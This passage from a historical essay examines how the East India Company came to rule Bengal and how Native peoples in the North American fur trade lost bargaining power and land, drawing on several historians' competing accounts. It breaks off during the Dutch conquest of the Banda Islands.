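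By then a group of powerful men in Bengal also wanted a new ruler, including the Jagat Seths, the bankers who managed the nawabs' finances, and Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's generals. Historians disagree about who began the plot. According to the military history blog Weapons and Warfare, the courtiers started without the Company, rightly worried that it would turn events to its own advantage, but approached its agent William Watts in May because it had money and guns. Welsch writes that Clive stirred up the conspiracy. Critics of the newer histories, whose case Marshall summarises, argue that the British engineered the whole crisis for their own purposes. Marshall accepts that the British may have been encouraging the nawab's opponents even before the nawab took Calcutta.

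On 23 June 1757 Clive led about 2,000 sepoys and 900 Europeans against the nawab's much larger army at Plassey. Mir Jafar kept his troops out of the fighting, and the nawab's army broke. The Indian historian K. M. Panikkar called Plassey "a transaction, not a battle". Siraj-ud-daula's enemies killed him soon after the defeat, and Mir Jafar took the throne under British protection.

Mir Jafar paid heavily for his throne. According to Marshall, the British army and navy each received about £275,000 to share. Based on the Scroll.in figure, the combined £550,000 or so was more than the silver the Company had sent out in four average years. Commanders received personal payments on top of this. The House of Commons later put Clive's own receipts at £234,000.

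Shareholders and taxpayers in Britain had paid for much of the force of soldiers and ships, while the men who chose to use it collected the presents. After February 1757 the British commanders in Bengal were in much the same position as the settlers in the land example who profited from war itself. A nawab who kept his promises to the Company could let them continue its trade and their own private trade, but he had no reason to give them a fortune.

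### From making nawabs to collecting taxes

Mir Jafar soon fell behind with what he had promised. In 1760 the Company's council at Calcutta replaced him with his son-in-law Mir Qasim, who handed over the revenue of three districts and gave presents to members of the council.

Meanwhile, private trade boomed. Few customs officers now dared to stop an Englishman's goods. Company servants and their Indian agents carried salt, tobacco and betel nut through the interior without paying duty, although these goods were for consumers in Bengal and not for the Company's export trade. This deprived Mir Qasim of revenue and Indian merchants of business. In 1762 he reached a compromise with the Company's governor, Henry Vansittart, under which private British traders would pay a duty of 9 per cent, much less than their Indian competitors paid. The rest of the council rejected the agreement, so in 1763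 Mir Qasim abolished inland duties for all traders.

The council demanded that he bring them back for Indians.

This is the best evidence that the Company's servants were fighting to keep an advantage over their competitors. Under Mir Qasim's concession they would still pay no customs duties, but neither would anyone else. Their special exemption had earned the shareholders nothing. The quarrel turned into a war. The council put Mir Jafar back on the throne, and Mir Qasim allied with the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam II, and the ruler of Awadh, the rich province to the west.

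A Company army of 5,300 sepoys, 850 Europeans and 20 field guns defeated them at Buxar in October 1764. Marshall calls the battle very hard fought. It is better evidence of the Company's military strength than Plassey, because this time the opposing army was willing to fight.

The following year, in the Treaty of Allahabad, the emperor gave the Company the diwani, the right to collect the revenue of Bengal and the neighbouring provinces of Bihar and Orissa. The Company promised him 2.6 million rupees a year in return. The nawab kept his title and an allowance. His officials continued to collect the revenue until 1772, and when the Company took over, it still relied on the same landlords and revenue contractors.

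Estimates of the diwani's value vary. Marshall gives about £3 million a year, and Bowen gives £2 million to £4 million. Roy puts the revenue of the three provinces at £2.6 million in 1764, just before the grant. Clive told Parliament in 1769 that the Company was receiving £5 million to £6 million, roughly double the modern estimates, but he was defending his own achievement. Even the lowest of these figures is more than sixteen times the silver shipped out in an average year before the conquest.

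It is not clear that anyone had planned this. In January 1759 Clive had raised the possibility of ruling Bengal in a letter to William Pitt, the minister directing Britain's war. Marshall thinks Clive seriously planned for it only in 1765, when he returned to India and knew the nawab's government had no strength left. "We must indeed become the Nabobs ourselves in Fact, if not in Name", he wrote that year. Most of the Company's servants had wanted smaller things, such as a trading concession, a grant of revenue or a more obliging nawab. But each success left the nawab less able to refuse the next demand, each new nawab owed more than the last, and by 1765 the nawab had conceded almost everything.

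### How Bengal's taxes bought Bengal's cloth

The new revenue changed how the Company paid for its goods. Suppose a bale of cloth cost £100 in Bengal. Before the conquest, the Company sent out £100 in silver to buy it, so Bengal had one bale less and £100 more. After 1765, the Company could buy the bale without sending any silver. Its collectors took £100 in tax from Bengal's villages, and its buyers spent that money on the cloth. The weavers were still paid, but Bengal as a whole lost the bale and received nothing in return.

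Comparative advantage still applied after the conquest, because Bengal's weavers made cloth that the English could not match and the Company still wanted it. But the Company no longer had to pay for it with its own money. It sent very little silver to Bengal after 1757 and bought goods with its surplus tax revenue instead. This continued until 1813, when Parliament made the Company separate the accounts of its government from those of its trade.

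The Company spent much of the revenue on its army instead of on cloth. Roy calculates that by 1796–97 direct military spending took 81 per cent of the revenue across Bengal, Madras and Bombay. In 1793 Parliament required the Company to spend its revenue first on the army and navy, then on debt interest and administration, and only then on goods for export.

Indian nationalist writers later called the loss a drain of wealth. In *Measuring Colonial Extraction*, Nogues-Marco (2020) used the Company's budgets to measure heavy land taxes, spending on the imperial army and administration, and exports for which India received no payment, and concluded that there was a drain through these three channels. The economic historian Morris D. Morris argued that low productivity had held India back, and Roy considers the drain hard to define and harder to measure. These scholars are partly answering different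 questions. The Company plainly did take goods out of Bengal that Bengal had paid for. How much richer the province would otherwise have been depends on what its own rulers would have done with the taxes, and that cannot be learned from budgets.

Before 1757, weavers who disliked the Company's price could look for a Dutch, French or Asian buyer, which gave them a little leverage. Afterwards the Company was also the government, and this changed whom weavers could sell to. Critics whose account Marshall summarises say that monopolies drove merchants out of business and forced down weavers' earnings. The historians they criticise think parts of the economy stayed buoyant into the early years of Company rule, and date the displacement of Indian merchants and bankers to the early nineteenth century.

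The Company's interests as a buyer and as a ruler could also conflict. A House of Commons committee examined the Company's use of revenue to buy goods in its Ninth Report of 1783, reprinted in *The Works of the Right Honourable Edmund Burke*. Company servants at the main silk stations had warned that keeping private buyers out of the silk trade would eventually reduce the revenue. A district whose silk fetches less can pay less tax. The directors replied that they could not understand how excluding private buyers could have this effect.

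### The famine of 1770

In 1769 the rains failed, and between one and ten million people starved to death in the famine that followed, according to Robins. The range is wide because few of the deaths were counted. Warren Hastings, who became governor of Bengal in 1772, thought at least a third of the population had died.

Drought started the famine, but the Company's rule made it harder to survive. Roy notes that the famine wiped out some of the early gains in revenue. Yet Hastings told the directors in 1772 that collections were higher in 1771 than in 1768, before the famine, because collectors had used force to keep them up.

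A secure ruler with a stake in Bengal's whole output would have had good reason to cut taxes until the fields were back in use. The people who governed Bengal had less reason to do so, because the Company's employees hoped to go home rich within a few years and its directors had bills to meet in London.

### Whom the conquest paid

The Company's largest new expense was a payment to the British government. In 1767 Parliament opened an inquiry into the Company's affairs, and some politicians claimed that Bengal belonged to the Crown. The Company settled by agreeing to pay £400,000 a year, more than three times what it had been spending on silver. Its shareholders also had high expectations of Bengal, and they bid up the share price in a bubble that peaked in 1769.

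Within three years of the settlement the Company could not keep up the payments. Srivastava blames corruption, the cost of its wars and the loss of its American tea sales to Dutch smugglers. In 1772, seven years after the Company had acquired one of the richest tax systems in Asia, its directors asked the government for help. The government provided a £1.5 million bailout with conditions. The Regulating Act of 1773 put a governor-general over the Company's possessions in India, and an act of 1784 gave the government final authority over them. The Company's debts in India rose from 120 per cent of its revenue there in 1793 to more than 300 per cent in 1809.

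The conquest therefore looks like a poor business decision. The shareholders had a few boom years, then a crash, and gradually lost their company. But they were not ruined. When Parliament ended the Company's trade in 1833, it guaranteed that they would go on receiving a dividend, paid from Indian taxes.

The Company's employees and officers did far better than its shareholders. They kept the presents they received after Plassey regardless of the share price, and they also profited from the boom in private trade. Parliament investigated Clive's fortune but let him keep it.

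The British state made large gains from the Company, but it also took on a large risk from a private business. It was already earning a lot from the Company before any conquest. In 1756 the directors pointed out to a minister that duties on Asian goods brought the government four times as much as the shareholders received in dividends. Hutkova, Dal Bó and colleagues (2025), in *Company-state at home*, argue that Britain's ability to raise revenue owed something to the Company as well as to the state's own officials. The Company was also entangled in the government's borrowing, so its failure could damage public credit. By 1773 people were saying that the loss of India would bring "a national bankruptcy". A government that disliked new conquests therefore had a strong reason to pay for them whenever it thought the earlier ones were in danger.

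The Company's Indian allies had mixed fortunes. Sepoys received regular pay, and some bankers kept lending to the new government. The Jagat Seths, a banking family, had helped put Mir Jafar on the throne, hoping he would be a safer ruler, but in 1763 Mir Qasim had the two heads of the family killed. Cultivators and weavers, who had no part in these alliances, bore most of the cost.

### Explaining the change

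Marshall holds the men in India mainly responsible, and borrows the term "sub-imperialism" for expansion that local agents drive without orders from home. The directors repeatedly told their servants to stay out of Indian politics and acquire no territory, because they could not see how any commercial gain would cover the cost. But a reply took ten months, and the servants had private reasons to disobey. Berger largely agrees, and adds that the directors went along with the intervention in Bengal, though with less enthusiasm than the men who carried it out.

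Edmond Smith judges the directors more harshly. He argues that letters between India and London show conquest being treated as an investment, and that the directors defended the cost of troops and fleets by pointing to the returns. This directly contradicts Marshall's account, though some of the disagreement may be a matter of timing, since directors who would never have ordered the conquest could still defend it once the revenue was coming in. Marshall himself observes that official policy opposed the conquests but never reversed them, and that London supplied much of the force that made them possible.

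In *The Company-State* (2011), Philip Stern argues that the Company had been governing people since the seventeenth century, and so disputes the idea that it was a trading firm that turned into a government in the 1750s. Peers (2012), reviewing the book, notes that the Company struck coins, executed criminals on the island of St Helena, and in 1687 gave Madras a mayor and twelve aldermen. Its officials there also decided who could carry an umbrella. In 1689 the directors wrote to Bombay that revenue "must make us a nation in India".

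This is good evidence that the Company knew how to govern and that its directors had once wanted to govern more, but it does not explain why the Company moved from trade to rule when it did. The directors wrote that letter during a war they were losing, and their successors then spent more than fifty years buying cloth.

Roy's explanation is about finance. To raise armies, many Indian rulers gave commanders and other powerful men a share of the right to tax, and long wars therefore left the rulers with less money and less control. The Company kept its revenue in one treasury and paid regular soldiers from it. It was also lucky to hold Bengal, which Roy estimates yielded £52 a square mile in 1795, compared with about £14 in the southern state of Mysore after the Company had defeated it. Between 1764 and 1818 the revenue of British India rose from £3 million to £13 million, while the main Indian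 states lost revenue.

Revenue from Bengal explains much of why the Company went on to conquer most of India. It explains less about the conquest of Bengal itself, because the Company did not yet have that revenue when it fought at Plassey. Wilson's description of the Company as an "armed bureaucracy" also does not fully explain why the conquest happened when it did, since the Company was already one in 1690.

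Indian allies matter more in explaining the events of 1757. Open, an Indian magazine, quotes Roy's view that many Indians distrusted one another, preferred British rule to the local alternatives and helped the Company to form a state. Merchants had moved to the Company's ports for safety, and Indians made up most of its army. But the men behind Plassey had agreed to replace one nawab with another, which is weak evidence that they chose the Company as their ruler. Roy himself is wary of attributing anyone's success to bankers' support. Indian rulers depended on bankers just as much, and Indian merchants and the Company often distrusted each other.

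The Company lost the war of 1686, even though its directors in London had wanted it and supplied the troops. It won in 1757, when the directors wanted their trade back and had no plan to take Bengal. Their wishes do not seem to have decided the outcome of either war. By 1757 the nawab was isolated, and some of his own bankers and generals wanted him gone. The Company had a field army at Madras because of a war with another enemy, and its officers had already learned how much an Indian prince would pay for help. Welsch stresses that the conquest needed two settlements with different histories, since the quarrel and the wealth came from Calcutta and the soldiers came from Madras.

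No change in what Bengal sold, or in how much Europeans wanted it, appears anywhere in this list.

### What the records show about motive

Srivastava used the records of 16,740 meetings of the Company's directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795, and counted how often the directors discussed the Company's sovereign rights from 1750 to 1775. These discussions increased around peace agreements with rival companies and after the diwani, and peaked in 1773, when Parliament was trying to regulate the Company. She argues from this that war and diplomacy led the directors to think of the Company as sovereign in its own right. The timing fits her argument, since the claims grew after the conquest.

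Counting discussions shows what the directors were arguing about and when, but it is a weaker guide to what they wanted, because they were usually arguing with someone. In 1767, during the inquiry into who should have Bengal's revenue, the Company's secretary told the House of Commons, "We don't want conquest and power; it is commercial interest only we look for". The same year, the directors were claiming that the revenue belonged to the Company alone. They also had a legal reason to avoid the word *conquest*, since territory won in war might belong to the Crown, while a grant from the Mughal emperor could count as the Company's private property.

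Letters from India have the opposite bias. A servant who had started a war against orders needed to show that it had been necessary, and preferably that it would be profitable. The calculations of profit that Edmond Smith finds in these letters may therefore be reasons that servants expected the directors to accept, rather than the servants' actual motives.

Private gain is the most poorly recorded motive in the archive. Nogues-Marco could measure only the transfers British law recognised, because the Company's accountants did not enter bribes in the books. The payments after Plassey are unusually well documented, but Marshall thinks every use of the army in these years probably involved private payments of some kind.

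## The North American fur trade and the loss of Native leverage

Native peoples in the North American fur trade lost their land after much of what they could withhold from Europeans had lost its value, whereas Bengal fell while Europeans still wanted its cloth as much as ever. The timing in North America varied by region, and the people who took the land were usually not those who had bought the furs.

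The fur trade began as a sideline for European fishermen off Newfoundland, who swapped knives and cloth for pelts. It became a business in the late sixteenth century, when beaver hats came into fashion. Beaver have short, barbed hairs that hatters could press into felt, which resists water and keeps its shape when wet. French traders worked inland from the St Lawrence River, while the Dutch and then the English traded through Albany. In 1670 the English Crown chartered the Hudson's Bay Company and gave it a monopoly on trade in all the land whose rivers flow into Hudson Bay, without consulting the people who lived there.

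### Why traders needed Native peoples

Native hunters caught the beaver and Native traders carried the skins to market, as the economic historians Ann Carlos and Frank Lewis describe. The Hudson's Bay Company built its posts on the shore of Hudson Bay and waited for sellers. Many sellers were middlemen who had bought skins from hunters farther inland. French traders went inland but still relied on Native hunters for the furs.

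For some decades Native people also did part of the hatters' work by wearing the furs. After a year or more of wear, the long outer hairs fell out and the coating on the short ones broke down, which made the fur easier to felt. Between 1713 and 1726 these worn skins sold in London for an average of 6.6 shillings, compared with 5.5 shillings for skins that hunters had only dried. Hatters then learned to treat dried skins with mercury and nitric acid, which had a similar effect, and from 1736 to 1752 dried skins sold for more than worn ones every year. Native suppliers had lost a little leverage, though the hatters still needed their beaver.

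Native sellers could also refuse to trade. Carlos and Lewis estimate that hunting, gathering and other traditional work still took at least 75 to 80 per cent of Native labour in the subarctic during the eighteenth century. People there bought no food from Europeans and sold fish and fowl to the posts. A hunter who disliked the Company's prices could go home and still eat, while a post without furs lost money for its owners.

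That fallback got worse as guns and kettles replaced older tools, because guns need powder, shot and repairs. Historians disagree about how much worse it got. *The Indian and the Fur Trade*, a survey of research in the journal Manitoba History, notes that the historian E. E. Rich never questioned the assumption that superior European goods had made Native people economically dependent. There is some evidence against that assumption for the eighteenth century, when the Company had to send gunsmiths to its posts because its customers inspected the metal closely and flawed guns broke in the cold.

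### The middle ground

In the Great Lakes region, which they called the *pays d'en haut* (upper country), the French needed Native peoples as allies as well as suppliers. Richard White (1991) describes the arrangement that developed there after about 1650 in *The Middle Ground*. Many of the region's villagers were refugees from wars with the Iroquois, and most spoke Algonquian languages. They called the French governor at Quebec "Onontio" and treated him as a father.

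The villagers expected a father to give presents and settle quarrels among his children, while French officials expected him to give orders. Both sides could use the word because each understood it in its own way, and from many such misunderstandings they built customs that were neither purely French nor purely Algonquian. White calls this process, and the region where it took hold, the middle ground. The middle ground depended on a rough balance of power, in which each side wanted something from the other and could not get it by force. Whites, he writes, "could neither dictate to Indians nor ignore them".

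To maintain their alliance, the French gave away goods, mediated between villages and "covered the dead", which meant giving presents to a victim's relatives so that they would not take revenge. The French officer Bougainville complained of the "eternal little detail" of this work. When Onontio, the French governor, gave up mediating and used force, his allies began looking for protection against him. The alliance depended partly on gifts, so a buyer who wanted only furs would have had less reason to give them.

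White warns against romanticising this world, which could be violent and horrifying. Other historians doubt that it existed as he describes it. Gilles Havard argues that the French were the masters of the region and used mediation to manipulate their allies. White agrees that mediation gave the French power, but replies that its forms were mostly Native and that the Potawatomis mediated before the French did. Havard's view also fails to explain why a government that could command its allies would have accepted so much expense and trouble.

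James Merrell found no middle ground in Pennsylvania, where he thinks the negotiators' mistrust produced nothing. The growing number of farmers there may also be part of the reason. White replies that he never claimed to describe every colony. In *What Is the Middle Ground, Anyway?*, Philip Deloria (2006) concludes that the idea applies in only a limited number of other places because it rests on roughly equal power.

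### What the Company's accounts show

Carlos and Lewis have used the Hudson's Bay Company's unusually complete records to measure the value of Native leverage. The company kept its accounts in "made beaver", a unit equal to the value of one prime beaver skin. At York Factory, its largest post, a blanket officially cost 7 made beaver and a gallon of brandy cost 4. In 1740 Native customers there spent 44 per cent of their income from furs on guns, ammunition, knives and other tools, 9 per cent on household goods, 24 per cent on tobacco and alcohol, and 23 per cent on other luxuries, mostly cloth.

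The best evidence on leverage comes from comparing three Hudson's Bay Company posts whose beaver was sold in Europe. In *Property Rights, Competition and Depletion in the Eighteenth-Century Canadian Fur Trade* (1999), Carlos and Lewis found that Fort Albany and York Factory had to compete with French traders, while Churchill, farther north, did not. The average London price of a beaver skin rose from about 5 shillings in 1713 to more than 16 in 1763. The rise had little effect on what hunters received at Churchill, but the Company raised the prices it paid them at the other two posts. An index of what a fur would buy at Fort Albany stayed close to 70 from 1713 to 1731, then jumped to 81 in 1732, when the French trader La Vérendrye entered the region. York Factory had a similar jump in 1738, when he built a post in its hinterland.

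Comparative advantage sets only a range for the price, and here a rival buyer moved the price within that range in the sellers' favour. The comparison between regions is imperfect, since the French presumably chose where to go partly for the furs. But prices jumped when La Vérendrye arrived, and long-standing differences between the regions can't easily explain that timing.

The higher prices also wore down the resource that gave the hunters their leverage. Carlos and Lewis model the yearly growth of a beaver population of size X as

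aX − bX²,

where a is the fastest rate at which it can grow and b is a divided by the largest population the land can support. To take invented numbers, let a be 0.3 and the largest population 100,000. A population of 50,000 then adds 7,500 beaver a year, the most that hunters can take every year without reducing it. At 25,000 it adds only 5,625. Hunters who go on taking 7,500 will shrink it faster and faster.

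In their simulations, beaver numbers stayed near the most productive level until the 1730s, then fell to about half that level. The Company also took in fewer skins. Fort Albany received about 23,000 a year in 1748 and 1749, fewer than 6,000 in 1756, and 3,600 in 1770. York Factory's average fell from 34,300 in the early 1740s to 15,500 in the 1760s. Their *Indians, the Beaver, and the Bay* (1993) found that beaver numbers also declined around Churchill, but that hunters overharvested only around Fort Albany and York Factory, the two posts that faced French competition.

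Trading accounts show that Native hunters took more beaver when prices rose and devoted a larger share of their spending to luxuries. Older histories had held that they wanted a fixed amount of goods and would hunt less. Native custom barred outsiders from taking furs for trade on another people's territory but let anyone kill beaver for food, a sensible rule where a bad hunt could mean starvation. A hunter who spared a beaver one winter therefore could not count on finding it the next. The Company also had little reason to conserve beaver once the French might buy whatever furs it left.

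These estimates are less certain than they appear. Scott Stephen (2012), reviewing Carlos and Lewis's book *Commerce by a Frozen Sea* (2010), objects that the conclusions about Native labour build one estimate on another, including guesses at how many furs went to the French and how long it took to trap a beaver. He also doubts that the number of furs the Company bought consistently reflects the number of animals killed. Theodore Binnema (2012) notes that Carlos and Lewis are wrong to say beaver have no important predators except people. But he adds that their finding of overhunting agrees with other recent research, and he finds their case that hunters worked harder when prices rose compelling.

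Hudson Bay was probably an exception, according to *For the Want of a Good Hat*, a review in the online history journal Commonplace, because it was isolated from most of the politics and violence of the colonies to the south. The Hudson Bay accounts are good evidence of what competition between buyers did for sellers, but much poorer evidence of what happened where armies and farmers were nearby.

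### What the trade cost Native peoples

Disease did the most damage. In 1837 an American Fur Company steamboat carried smallpox up the Missouri River, and the epidemic killed most of the Mandan people. Farther north, Hudson's Bay Company traders vaccinated many of their suppliers. They may have had other motives too, but their business depended on keeping hunters alive.

York Factory sold 494 gallons of alcohol in 1740, which was no more than ten two-ounce drinks a year for each adult in the region. Commonplace gives a yearly figure of 279 drinks for American colonists. But the York Factory average covers a huge hinterland and doesn't show what happened to people who lived beside a post. Around 1800, rival companies in the northwest also used rum to win customers, and did so more freely than York Factory did in 1740.

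The role of debt is harder to judge, because credit protected the Angolan villagers in Leeson's study from robbery. But at the Company's posts, according to eCampusOntario's *Economies prior to the late 20th Century*, suppliers received store credit instead of cash, so they had to spend their earnings where they had sold their furs. The Company began to pay in cash only in the late nineteenth century, when railways were bringing rival traders closer.

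In the United States, debt became a way to get Native land. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1803 that when Native leaders owed more than they could pay, they became "willing to lop them off by a cession of lands". Traders who held these debts could collect from the treaty money, which gave them a direct interest in the sale.

The trade also worsened wars between Native nations, though historians disagree about how much. George Hunt blamed competition over beaver for the seventeenth-century wars between the Hurons and the Iroquois. Allen Trelease gave more weight to social institutions such as the blood feud. White treats Iroquois warfare as a complicated product of European expansion and warns readers not to mistake it for normal Native warfare. Iroquois attacks had made refugees of many of the villagers of the middle ground.

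For these reasons, some writers object to calling the trade a partnership. The Josephy Library, which specialises in the history of the American West, says Native people supplied most of the furs and controlled the land and waterways, but the fur companies made the profits. Carlos and Lewis stress that the exchange was voluntary, and argue that Native incomes around the Bay were close to those of poor English families, with better food and worse housing. Stephen thinks the two groups' incomes are not comparable. Native suppliers could have earned a fair income from furs even if the companies took most of the profit. The word "partnership" also wrongly suggests shared control, since Native suppliers had no say in what the Company did with its charter, which turned out to matter a great deal.

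### Losing allies in 1763 and 1815

In the 1763 Treaty of Paris, France and Spain gave up their claims to North America east of the Mississippi. According to a Macmillan history textbook, the Native nations of the region had not lost the war and took no part in the treaty. But the treaty removed the rival power that had made their friendship valuable to the British.

With France gone, General Jeffery Amherst, the British commander, saw no reason to keep paying for an alliance. He immediately stopped the customary gifts and, according to Our American Revolution's *Pontiac's Rebellion*, tried to restrict the trade in weapons and gunpowder. He had overlooked the harm that Native warriors could still do. A loose coalition of nations around the Great Lakes and the Ohio Valley captured nine forts and killed some 2,500 white people, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia. Mount Vernon, the museum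 at George Washington's estate, describes the result as a stalemate that led Britain to recognise Native autonomy, which angered its own colonists.

In 1763, Native peoples around the Great Lakes and the Ohio lost the French as an ally and a source of supplies, but their warriors won back some of the lost leverage. The Crown reserved the right to buy Native land, which held back settlers but left Native sellers with only one buyer. Farther north, competition for furs continued after France's defeat. Within about a decade, merchants in Montreal had formed partnerships that bought furs deep in the interior, and the largest, the North West Company, became the Hudson's Bay Company's main rival.

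After the American Revolution, the British in Canada and the new United States were rivals across the Great Lakes, and Native nations could again look to one for help against the other. They lost that option with the War of 1812. To get peace, British negotiators dropped their initial demand for a protected Native territory between the two powers. South of the lakes, Native nations never again had a European ally in a war against the United States.

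The settler population was growing at the same time. Ohio had about 45,000 settlers in 1800 and 581,000 people in 1820. David Wishart, in *Treaties*, an encyclopedia entry on the Great Plains, writes that early treaties in both the United States and Canada were about peace and friendship, because neither government could defeat the Native nations. After 1812 the population balance shifted toward the settlers, and treaties became a way to acquire land. White dates the end of the middle ground to when Native peoples could no longer force whites onto it. The loss of the British alliance and the growth in settlement happened too close together for anyone to say how much each weakened Native leverage. But settlers kept coming whether or not Britain was at war, so a British alliance would probably have delayed the loss of land in Ohio more than prevented it.

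### Losing buyers

The beaver's decline was local at first. According to Alloprof's *The Fur Trade*, a Quebec school resource, it affected Fort Albany and York Factory in the mid-eighteenth century, and beaver were becoming scarce around the Great Lakes by the early nineteenth. The companies could move west to find more, but most of the hunters' villages could not, and people in a hunted-out district had little left to withhold from traders.

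In the nineteenth century silk replaced beaver in fashionable men's hats. The change weakened demand for furs, which affected even peoples whose beaver were still plentiful. Some demand remained, because furriers still wanted mink, fox and otter for their looks, and the Hudson's Bay Company went on dealing in furs until the 1990s.

For two decades, Native traders in the northwest had played the Hudson's Bay Company and the North West Company off against each other, as earlier traders had done with the English and French. That competition ended in 1821, when the two firms merged under the Hudson's Bay Company name. The merged company was the only large buyer across most of what is now western and northern Canada until the late 1840s, when traders from the south began to compete seriously. If the trading post at Churchill is any guide, Native sellers got worse prices, but more of their beaver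 survived.

The merged company's next actions fit Olson's comparison of a settled ruler with a passing bandit. Where it expected to keep its monopoly, it tried to limit the beaver hunt so that stocks could recover. In the Snake River country, south of the Columbia, which it expected to lose to Americans, it sent brigades of its own trappers to strip the rivers, hoping that American trappers would then have no reason to come closer. Because the brigades caught most of the beaver themselves, the people who lived there lost much of their importance as suppliers.

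A people that had lost its beaver, its buyers and its allies was poorer and easier to push aside, but it would lose its land only if someone else wanted it. Fur companies usually wanted the forest left to hunters, because farmers cut it down, drove off the game and attracted rival traders. The Hudson's Bay Company therefore tried to keep settlers out. In 1857 a committee of the House of Commons asked George Simpson, who ran the Company's operations in North America, whether the country suited settlers. He said that most of it did not. Members then read him passages from his own travel book that praised the fertility of some of the same land.

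### British Columbia after 1858

Robin Fisher's *Contact and Conflict* (1977), a history of relations between Native peoples and Europeans in British Columbia, gives the clearest account of the difference between traders and settlers. Fisher argued that the fur trade there benefited both sides and that relations changed fundamentally only when settlers arrived. The traders were few and depended on Native suppliers, who drove hard bargains, chose the goods they wanted and kept control of their own societies.

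In 1858 prospectors found gold on the Fraser River, and more than 20,000 miners arrived within months, most of them through Victoria, a small Hudson's Bay Company town. They wanted the gravel bars where Native people fished and mined gold. That summer armed companies of miners fought the Nlaka'pamux people in the Fraser Canyon and burned villages. Britain created a colony on the mainland the same year.

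James Douglas, its first governor, was a fur trader who had to leave the Company to take the job. He had bought land on Vancouver Island through fourteen treaties in the early 1850s. On the mainland he made no treaties but set aside reserves, and often told his officials to let Native people choose the land. After he retired in 1864, Joseph Trutch, a surveyor and engineer drawn by the opportunities of settlement, took charge of land policy. Trutch shrank many of the reserves and denied that Native people had any real right to the land they claimed, and the new government paid nothing for most of the mainland.

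Critics have disputed both halves of Fisher's account. In *The Resettlement of British Columbia* (1997), the geographer Cole Harris argued that fur traders had relied on fear and on violence meant as a warning, as well as on exchange. He also collected evidence that smallpox had struck the southern coast in 1782, before the trade there had really begun. If so, the societies that Fisher described as flourishing were already suffering the effects of a catastrophic epidemic. These are strong objections to the picture of a benign trade, but they do less to weaken the contrast between trade and settlement, because a few dozen men in a fort could frighten people but could not occupy their valleys.

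Other critics deny that Native people became irrelevant to the economy after 1858. Rolf Knight, in *Indians at Work* (1978), and later John Lutz, in *Makúk* (2008), showed that they worked in large numbers in canneries, sawmills, farms and shipping. This corrects Fisher on an important point. It also makes the loss of land more troubling, because the government took the land even though employers in British Columbia needed Native labour for decades. Workers can withhold their labour from a cannery, but that does little to protect land that others want to farm.

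Disease also changed the balance. In 1862 a ship from San Francisco brought smallpox to Victoria. The authorities drove infected visitors out of their camps near the town, and the visitors carried the disease home to the northern coast. It killed many thousands. The miners' arrival, the change of government and the epidemic all happened within six years, so Fisher's date for the turning point is more convincing than his explanation, which gives too little weight to the deaths from smallpox.

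### The sale of Rupert's Land

The Hudson's Bay Company sold Rupert's Land, its charter territory east of the Rockies. The shift away from relying on furs alone began with the Company's shareholders. In 1863 the International Financial Society, a group of London financiers, bought control of the Company and sold its shares to investors who hoped to profit from land and settlement as well as furs. Canada wanted the prairies for farms and a route to the Pacific, and Britain wanted Canada to get them before the United States did.

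The Company signed the surrender in 1869, and it took effect in 1870. In return, the Company received £300,000, kept the land around its posts, and gained the right to claim a twentieth of the fertile belt of the southern prairies. It had told Parliament that the country was unfit for farmers, but it now owned land that would rise in value as more of them arrived.

The Hudson's Bay Company sold its territory to Canada for £300,000 without consulting the people who lived there. At the Red River settlement, in what is now Manitoba, the Métis, a people of mixed Native and European descent, stopped Canada's new governor at the border in 1869 and set up their own government under Louis Riel. Their resistance won a province and a promise of land before Canadian troops arrived. First Nations also objected to the sale. At treaty talks in 1874, the chief Pasqua said to a Company officer who had told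 him about the payment, "We want that money." Alexander Morris, the government's chief negotiator, printed the exchange in his account of the treaties.

Canada negotiated, unlike the government of British Columbia. Wishart describes how seven numbered treaties covered the prairies between 1871 and 1877. In the first two, the Swampy Crees and Chippewas gave up 52,400 square miles in return for reserves, schools, farm tools, and $3 per person at once and another $3 each year.

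Timing probably explains part of the difference from British Columbia, where miners arrived before the government had a plan for the land. Canada bought the Company's claim to the prairies before most settlers arrived, when the Plains nations still had horses and guns and greatly outnumbered the newcomers across much of the region. A war would have been very expensive for a new and thinly funded government. In 1875 Cree men stopped a crew building a telegraph line across land no treaty covered, and treaty commissioners came the following year.

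This leverage did not depend on furs, and it did not last. Commercial hunting for hides and meat, some of it by Native and Métis hunters, had been destroying the bison herds that fed the Plains nations. By about 1879 the herds had almost vanished from the Canadian prairies. Officials then controlled much of the food and withheld rations from bands that refused to move to their reserves.

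## Three shorter cases: the Banda Islands, Hokkaido and Hawaii

The people of the Banda Islands grew nutmeg, which Europeans badly wanted and could get nowhere else. Native hunters in North America lost that kind of advantage, but the Bandanese still had it in 1621, when the Dutch East India Company killed, enslaved or drove out most of them and grew nutmeg without them. The Ainu of Hokkaido and the Native Hawaiians lost their independence more slowly, the Ainu to a neighbouring state and the Hawaiians to foreign residents backed by American troops.

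### The Banda Islands

According to Het Scheepvaartmuseum, the Dutch national maritime museum, the Banda Islands in what is now eastern Indonesia were the only place where people grew nutmeg and mace until the middle of the eighteenth century. Both spices come from the same fruit, and Asian merchants traded rice and cloth for them. The islands had no king, and leading men, the *orang kaya*, handled the trade.

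The Dutch wanted the islanders to sell only to them. The islanders had little reason to agree, since the Company charged more than English or local traders did, according to Histori Bersama, a site that translates articles on Indonesian history. The islanders could withhold the world's whole supply of nutmeg or sell it to the English, but they numbered only about 15,000 and depended on imported food.

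An invented example shows why the Company cared so much about rivals. Suppose the islands yield 100 sacks a year. Europeans will pay 10 a sack if only 50 sacks reach them, but 4 a sack if all 100 do. If the Company controls the whole crop, it can sell half, throw the rest away and take in 500. If rivals get half the crop and everyone sells all they have, the Company takes in 200. So keeping rivals out is worth 300 a year to the Company.

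But the more tightly the Company restricts supply, the more a smuggled sack is worth. With the price at 10, an English captain can offer an islander 6 for a sack and still make a profit. A grower who has promised to sell only to the Dutch has a strong reason to break that promise, and because the islands had no king, nobody there could make all the growers keep it.

The Dutch took the islands in stages. In April 1609 Admiral Pieter Verhoeff landed 750 soldiers to build a fort on the island of Banda Neira, where the Portuguese had started one in 1529 and given up because of local hostility. The Bandanese killed Verhoeff and about 40 of his men, but the Dutch finished the fort. They pressed the *orang kaya* into contracts to sell only to the Dutch, but the islanders went on selling to others.

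In 1617 the Company's directors made Jan Pieterszoon Coen governor-general. Coen thought the Company would get its monopoly only by removing the Bandanese, according to Histori Bersama. In 1621 he led the expedition himself. *The Massacre of the Bandanese* (Raditya, 2017) lists at least 1,600 soldiers, 100 Japanese mercenaries and 300 Javanese prisoners. Coen's pretext was that the islanders had violated a contract that the Company had forced on them.

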